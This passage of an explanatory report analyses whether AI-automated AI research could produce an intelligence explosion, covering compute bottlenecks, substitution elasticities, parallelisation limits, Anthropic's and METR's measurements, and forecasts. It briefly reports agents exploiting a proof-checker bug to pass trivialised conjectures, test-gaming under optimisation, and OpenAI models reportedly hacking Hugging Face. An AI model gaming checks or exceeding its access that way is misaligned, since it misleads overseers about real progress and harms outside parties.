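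F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose that AI multiplies research labour while the hardware for experiments stays the same:

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this kind of formula into a growth equation like Jones's and worked out when progress would explode on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in the formula has to exceed β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a weight of one half, the product is only 0.3, so progress slows down, whereas the same λ and β would produce an explosion if σ were above 1. If σ is below 1, an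 explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A lot depends on σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. One estimate uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over that time, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

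But the AI models also grew enormously. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the next model to reveal much about it, the same chips can run fewer useful experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. With this measure of experiments, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which no amount of thinking can replace an experiment.

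Data from the same four companies thus support both answers, but neither estimate deserves much weight. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed it. The estimate near zero has a worse problem, because companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This nearly assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

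The disagreement is the more useful result, because it depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this helps only once. Better algorithms don't help, because they raise the effective size of the experiments and of the frontier model in the same proportion. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and think more research could plausibly improve the methods, but they call the evidence mixed.

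### The length of training runs

Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much months-long training runs would slow an automated company. The company might not have to train each model from scratch, because developers can repeatedly improve an existing model through further training and better tools. Nobody knows how far one model can be improved this way.

The other option is to make training more efficient, so that each run takes less time. But the more a company uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run, the less that run improves on the last model. Suppose the last run took three months, and the company's software then becomes eight times as efficient. Another three-month run would produce a model with eight times the effective compute of the last one, while a run of about six weeks would produce one with four times as much. An eleven-day run would only reproduce the last model.

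This bottleneck looks the most likely to delay an explosion without preventing it. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a three-month loop moved the tenfold point from 17 months to about 27, which is not a long delay. Forethought also expected training times to slow progress, but thought that plausible workarounds might still leave room for an explosion.

### Data, and knowing what counts as better

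Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies can't simply train a model on its own output instead, because performance then tends to level off or get worse. Once AI is better than people at a task, people may also have trouble producing examples worth copying.

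In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around the lack of human text. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the result. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. Parts of AI research work similarly, since an AI agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the score went up. The lack of human text is therefore unlikely to stop the feedback loop from starting. In biology, feedback comes from experiments that are slower and more expensive and give less clear results, so AI's abilities there might lag.

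But a rising score is only useful if it measures the right thing, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical account of recursive self-improvement published in Interconnects. AI agents can already reduce a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, but there has long been a gap between scoring better and being more useful to people. Lambert thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. The best researchers can make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would design neural networks automatically, but such software never changed his job.

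Genewein and colleagues call a more general version the Evaluation Problem. To keep improving, AI needs feedback that is detailed and quick, covers general ability and still works once the AI is better than any human examiner. Nobody knows how to provide this. Fixed tests soon become too easy, and if developers optimise AI hard to score well on a flawed test, it learns to exploit the flaws. Improvement could then stall or go in the wrong direction.

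AI agents can cheat even in mathematics. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues report, agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters thought these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating with a way to punish it.

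AI could help by writing new tests as fast as the old ones stop being useful. Developers could also set open-ended goals, such as making scientific progress, but then feedback comes rarely and improvement is slow. If neither approach works well enough, a company might record rapid gains on its own tests while its AI got only slightly better at research. To outsiders, and perhaps to the company itself, this would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

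Genewein and colleagues also discuss the "abstraction barrier", co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as models get today, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. No single person from that period would have managed it either, so the example is better evidence of how hard the problem is than of a weakness specific to AI. If the barrier is real, single models may level off near human level. Large groups of them could still achieve far more than people, but new concepts would have to be tested against the physical world, at the speed of ordinary science.

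### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Suppose AI could do 90 per cent of the work in AI research instantly, and people had to do the rest at their usual speed. The research would go ten times as fast and no faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job runs n times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p).

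Tadepalli builds a model of recursive self-improvement around this problem. In the model, a company has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of hardware for running AI researchers. Research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do only some of them. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing one of those tasks better also counts as an improvement in efficiency.

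In this model, σ measures how far plentiful work on one research task can make up for scarce work on another. Tadepalli assumes that it is below 1. If AI had unlimited compute for its share of the tasks, a, the company's research capacity would be at most

L ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. When σ is 0, this is the same limit as Amdahl's. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61, which comes from a model of automation by Epoch AI, and the difference is enormous:

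| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up in research capacity, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

These are ceilings, and a company gets near them only if its AI is efficient enough to supply the labour.

In this model, an explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI does more and more of the work it can already do, and progress is eventually limited by the people doing the rest. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, so its research capacity can never exceed that of its people and AI workers combined.

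Tadepalli measures "fast enough" by comparing each kind of progress with the growth of research labour. The efficiency returns are the familiar r. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the formula above doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress is fast enough only if both are greater than 1.

He pools four estimates of efficiency growth into a continuous rate of 0.92 a year. Research staff has grown at about 0.86 a year, and 0.92 ÷ 0.86 gives returns of 1.07. Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. He instead uses METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate.

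1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 per cent of that growth came from better software and the rest from more compute, which an explosion on fixed hardware would not have.
3. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.
4. Better software alone therefore shrinks the human-only work by nearly 70 per cent a year, which raises the ceiling fast enough to give capability returns of 3.45.

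All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from plausible ranges:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both, as an explosion requires | | | 49% |

He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws that produced one, and he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. In 37 per cent of draws, slow efficiency progress was the only obstacle, compared with 7 per cent for slow capability progress. (In another 7 per cent, both were too slow.)

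Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing everything else would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of the model's runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest comes from a study that retrained old model designs and concluded that most of the historical gains had depended on increasing scale, so some of the disagreement is about whether software would keep improving at all on fixed hardware.

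The estimate for capability may be less certain than its high central value suggests, because it uses a task's length to measure its difficulty. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. If the remaining human tasks are mostly of that kind, longer time horizons won't remove them at the rate Tadepalli calculates.

The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments, and counts only the hardware that runs AI researchers. A lack of compute for experiments might therefore have prevented some of the explosions that occur in 49 per cent of draws. On the other hand, AI never takes over every task in the model, and the model does not separately represent AI with better research judgement than any person. Including either possibility could make an explosion more likely. The 49 per cent could therefore be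 too high or too low.

### How many researchers can work at once

Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with spare hardware could start running twenty times as many AI researchers within hours. It is less obvious that there would be enough useful work for all of them.

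Jones's equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Even if all of today's engineers worked on improving the factory, its productivity would not double in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over.

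He therefore adds a second limit. Progress depends on either the amount of research labour and compute or the technology for dividing up the work and putting the results back together, whichever is scarcer. An accurate simulator of the factory would be technology of this kind, because engineers could then test many changes at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. What happens after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

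- If it keeps up with the growth of research inputs, the usual models are right.
- If it falls behind them but still improves faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Knowing r isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A value below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a value above 1 no longer guarantees one.

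Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't all happen at once. First, many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one shorter. Second, a million researchers need a million useful things to do. Lambert already sees the second problem on a small scale. One researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents, and some people gain more from thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could come up with 300 tasks for agents every day. He expects AI managers to reach a similar limit. Current models also resemble one another so closely that additional copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr together made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

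AI teams would have advantages too. New copies don't need years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs directly, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. But there would still be a limit at any moment on how many could work together, and raising it would take research.

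Hardly anyone has tried to measure how much faster research goes when more AI agents work on the same problem. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Until somebody measures this, the sudden speed-up from millions of automated researchers remains among the least certain parts of the forecasts.

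### Laboratories and chip factories

AI can propose a new drug or chip design very quickly, but cells still grow and chemicals still react at their own speed. Genewein and colleagues expect such delays to slow self-improvement wherever it depends on the physical world, above all in chip manufacturing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much science in general depends on thinking. Their formula combines cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment, and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because about 70 per cent of research spending goes on staff. With the physical inputs fixed, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour raises research effort by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. This is probably too high, because some of those staff work with their hands. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of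 1, which means that more thinking always helps, but it would eventually stop helping if thinking and laboratory work are complements.

Physical bottlenecks may limit what superintelligence can do for people more than they delay its arrival. Software research needs no new laboratories, so AI could become far more capable while new medicines still had to go through clinical trials. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback in algorithms might transform AI in only a few months. Other feedback loops might take five to twenty years, but could transform society even without superintelligence.

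Over several years, hardware can change too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback that a software-only analysis leaves out. Progress in one field of research helps others. For example, better software leads to better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Automation also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

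Much of the argument depends on that condition, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will matter. Even so, the result implies that if labour and compute turn out to be complements, an explosion on fixed hardware is very unlikely, but a slower one that includes chip production could still follow over several years.

### Small losses and long runs

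Lambert accepts that AI is transforming AI research, and he expects socially destabilising changes within a few years. But he doubts that recursive self-improvement will meet all three conditions for an explosion at once: the loop has to keep running, each generation has to bring larger improvements than the last, and friction must not offset the gains. In what he calls lossy self-improvement, AI becomes central to its own development, but the more agents and compute a company uses, the more of their work is wasted. Progress then looks closer to linear than exponential.

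Several mild bottlenecks could together keep progress from accelerating. If r would be 1.3 without friction, and poor feedback, duplicated work and waiting times each reduced it by a tenth, it would fall to 1.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.95, and progress would slow down. Most estimates of r are so close to 1 that modest losses could bring it below that threshold.

Lambert also expects AI to run out of easy ways to help once it has automated engineering and then routine research on models. After that, progress would depend on managing thousands of agents well or discovering a new paradigm, and he sees no simple way for AI to get from one stage to the next. Company leaders would also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. He doesn't consider this a large obstacle to progress, but he thinks it makes AI unlikely to develop its successors without human involvement.

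His case is weakest where it relies on the limits of current systems. Few people can direct 300 agents, but that is weak evidence about AI that is as good at managing research as at programming. The lack of new paradigms so far is also not strong evidence about AI researchers that don't exist yet. But he describes losses that companies already see, while much of the opposing case comes from models that leave those losses out.

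Thorstad questions how long acceleration could last. Because an explosion needs sustained growth, a bottleneck that has no effect at first can still end it later. For example, there might be enough experiments for the first hundredfold improvement but too few for the next. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is a strong assumption. Nobody knows at what point growth would level off in AI research.

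Thorstad could be right about this even if the early part of the curve were steep enough to overwhelm the institutions that have to respond. The losses Lambert describes would show up much earlier. If he is right, companies that double their number of AI agents should already be getting less from each doubling, long before AI can do all the research.

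## How fast it is going and how fast people expect it to go

Both the losses Lambert describes and the gains other researchers expect should be visible in the speed of AI progress. But the same transition can be fast by one measure of speed and slow by another.

### What counts as fast

The simplest measure is calendar time, such as the number of months between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. This measure matters to a legislature or a safety team that has to finish its work in that time.

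Another measure is economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff (an older word for the transition) slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Current growth is about 3 per cent a year.

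Researchers also ask how many times faster AI research goes than it does today. This multiple is connected to calendar time:

calendar time = years of progress needed at today's pace ÷ average multiple

Suppose the first AGI appears in January 2030 and the first superintelligence in July 2031, and AI research goes ten times as fast as today in between. Factories, laws and habits change more slowly. World output grows by 19 per cent a year from 2032 to 2035 and first doubles within a single year in 2038. Three people could accept these dates and still disagree about whether the transition was fast. One calls it fast because it took eighteen months. Another calls it slow by Christiano's definition, because output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one. The third says that eighteen months at ten times today's pace is fifteen years' worth of progress, so superintelligence was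 a long way from AGI and only the research was fast.

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham point out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, while Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that develops its successors fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by the first definition, but not yet by the last.

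Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress packed into months. A forecaster could therefore give an intelligence explosion a probability of zero under Cunningham's definition and one half under Chan's without contradiction.

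### How much of the research AI does

The most direct figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated Claude's part in the work on a scale by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

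Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures about itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measurements. The index also doesn't measure how important each piece of work was or how much time AI saved on it. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

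Part of the steep rise may come from how the scale works. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when people stop directing it closely, even if AI was already doing most of it, and many tasks may have moved up in the same few months. The index could jump again in the same way, because over 64 per cent of the work is now at AL3.

In early September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI was judging its own system, and people still set the research priorities. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI's September update also mentioned a pause in some training after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such pauses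 can limit how much automated researchers speed up progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

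An influential 2025 study gives good reason to discount such answers. It found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### How good AI is at research

Anthropic has also tested Claude on research tasks, with results that depend heavily on how much of the task people had already defined.

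Claude does best when success is measured by a number. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

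Another experiment gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic took the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and measured success by how much of that gap the agents closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Lambert's warning about the difference between a better score and a more useful model applies here.

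To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which had been shown how the session ended, then judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it relies on one Claude model's assessment of another.

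### Task horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon allows comparisons over a longer period and comes from outside the AI companies. It measures how long a task takes a person when AI can complete it half the time. Anthropic reports that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven months previously. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours. If the trend holds, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks.

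Anthropic presents this as evidence that progress is accelerating, but its three examples don't show that very clearly. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first of those years and eightfold in the second, so it doubled about every two and a half months and then every four. Single models scatter around any trend, so these figures aren't evidence of a slowdown either. Anthropic also says AI can reliably complete these tasks, which overstates a 50% success rate.

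METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Above that level, the current tests can't distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon, so an acceleration could begin without appearing in the data. Longer tasks are also expensive to create, because someone has to measure how long skilled people take to do them.

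Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, examined the spring of 2026, when new models were arriving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. Todd concluded that an acceleration might have started but that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and could be explained by an unusually large increase in training compute that the company might not be able to repeat.

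### Is the research itself going faster?

The pace of AI research as a whole matters most to the feedback loop, and none of these measurements captures it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

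AI could write most of the code and multiply people's output by four without doubling the pace of research, because people's work is only one of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, four times as much labour raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The poll and the Risk Report could therefore both be right.

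By the same calculation, with that weight, AI would have to increase labour eightfold to double the pace of research, and a thousandfold to make it ten times as fast.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is a small step, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

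Their calculation follows one extra point around the loop:

1. An AI that is one point more capable raises research effort by some percentage, which is the unknown.
2. More research effort improves algorithms in about the same proportion. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and compute for experiments, which makes the returns to research about 1.
3. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable. Doubling the effective compute behind a model adds about 4.5 points.

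If the percentage in step 1 is 15, algorithms become about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds about one more point. Each point is then enough to produce the next, and above 15 per cent progress accelerates by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual percentage from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. At 9 per cent, one extra point brings a little over half a point in the next round, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of a little over two points. The loop more than doubles the value of an improvement that comes from elsewhere, but it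 can't keep going without such improvements.

The estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overstate their gains and labour is only part of research. If Anthropic's research is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, as the company believed in August, the figure is at most about 4 per cent.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list puts the improvement from all sources at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that number and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below their own estimate of 9 per cent but still above the lower figure of 4 per cent. Other evidence could raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.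 If research inputs are growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, the returns to each unit of input are lower. The METR note describes the whole calibration as very loose and a first draft.

Still, "not currently strong enough" seems the best reading of the evidence. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

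The loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, total compute would fall only by half, and then the gains would stop. Some components also have their own limits. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of training than with others.

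They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the wider economy needs. An acceleration requires only the narrow ones, and they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might then produce breakthroughs in mathematics and software while messier work improved slowly. This would be a fast takeoff by the research multiple but might not be a takeoff at all by Christiano's measure.

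Better data could settle much of this. No company publishes how much of its research budget it spends on running AI researchers. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

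### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had three parts. The first was about whether and how AI would automate AI research. The second was about whether companies would release such systems and how other organisations would respond, and the third was about risks and regulation.

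| View or topic | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| AI will progress from coding to autonomous research | 17 |
| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 |
| Compute could be a limiting factor | 11 |
| Data could be a limiting factor | 5 |
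| AI could not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

Most of these numbers count how often a subject came up, so a low number doesn't mean that the other participants disagreed. The groups in the first and third rows overlap by at least 11 people, who expressed doubts about explosive growth but also ranked automated AI research among the most serious risks. They may have been thinking of a concern that 17 participants mentioned, that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which could happen without explosive growth.

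Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of current methods. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false, while sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Participants also said believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and one academic said that raising the subject at a university could get someone treated as a crackpot. So neither group's opinion is a neutral reading of the technical evidence.

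Field and colleagues gave participants a definition of an intelligence explosion that makes the answers harder to use in forecasting. It described each generation of AI as improving faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth". In Jones's equation, growth is exponential at the exact boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Two participants could agree that an explosion was possible and have very different growth curves in mind.

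The participants were not a random sample, and one author did the main coding of the transcripts alone. The interviews are also a year old. Several participants said AI could then do software tasks of one or two hours, and one chose 40-hour tasks as a milestone to put a date on.

Among the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. If the first group is right, measurements of public models will increasingly lag behind what the companies have.

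### How long from AGI to superintelligence?

Most forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive rather than how long the transition to superintelligence will take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, collects many of them. Prediction markets and models based on compute put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI experts, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey one year before.

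It is tempting to subtract such dates from each other to find out how long experts expect the next stage to take, but this can go badly wrong. Imagine a forecaster who considers three futures equally likely:

| AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 2035 | 2055 | 20 years |
| 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |

The forecaster's median dates for AGI and superintelligence are 2035 and 2051, which are 16 years apart, but their median for the gap itself is one year. Researchers would have to ask about the gap directly to learn this. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's wording can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

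Forecasts of how long the transition will take measure it between different points. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) gave a median of 2.9 years between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Most of that period comes before AGI. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in the widely read 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, starts at AGI. It predicts that hundreds of millions of AGIs would make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, rapidly taking AI from human level to vastly superhuman. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, puts less than a year between AI that outperforms the best programmers and superintelligence.

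These shorter forecasts assume more than the tenfold calculation by Chan and colleagues, which already uses generous values. In the first year after full automation, their calculation gives about 3.7 doublings of software efficiency, or roughly 17 months of progress at today's pace. Situational Awareness predicts a decade of progress in the same time. Most of the difference comes from the jump at full automation, which Chan and colleagues leave out.

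Other forecasts concern whether progress will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, it would then grow a thousandfold a year. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance that AI could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The two forecasts are compatible, because AI could do all the research and still not speed it up threefold, for instance if it had too little compute for experiments. Clark also works for a company that is trying to build such AI, and he had seen nine more months of progress than the study's forecasters.

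Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI does months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such trends depend on companies continuing to build data centres, but local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

All these forecasts are about how fast AI research will go, and hardly any estimate how much progress separates AGI from superintelligence. If research goes ten times as fast as it does today, a gap that would take five years to close at today's pace takes six months, and one that would take fifty years takes five. The first AGI will probably already be superhuman at many things, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap, but the abilities AI acquires last may also be the hardest to improve.

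## What happens to human oversight

However fast the transition goes, AI will do more and more of the research, and someone has to check that the resulting systems are aligned, meaning that they do what people want. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a capable one could do so while appearing to behave well.

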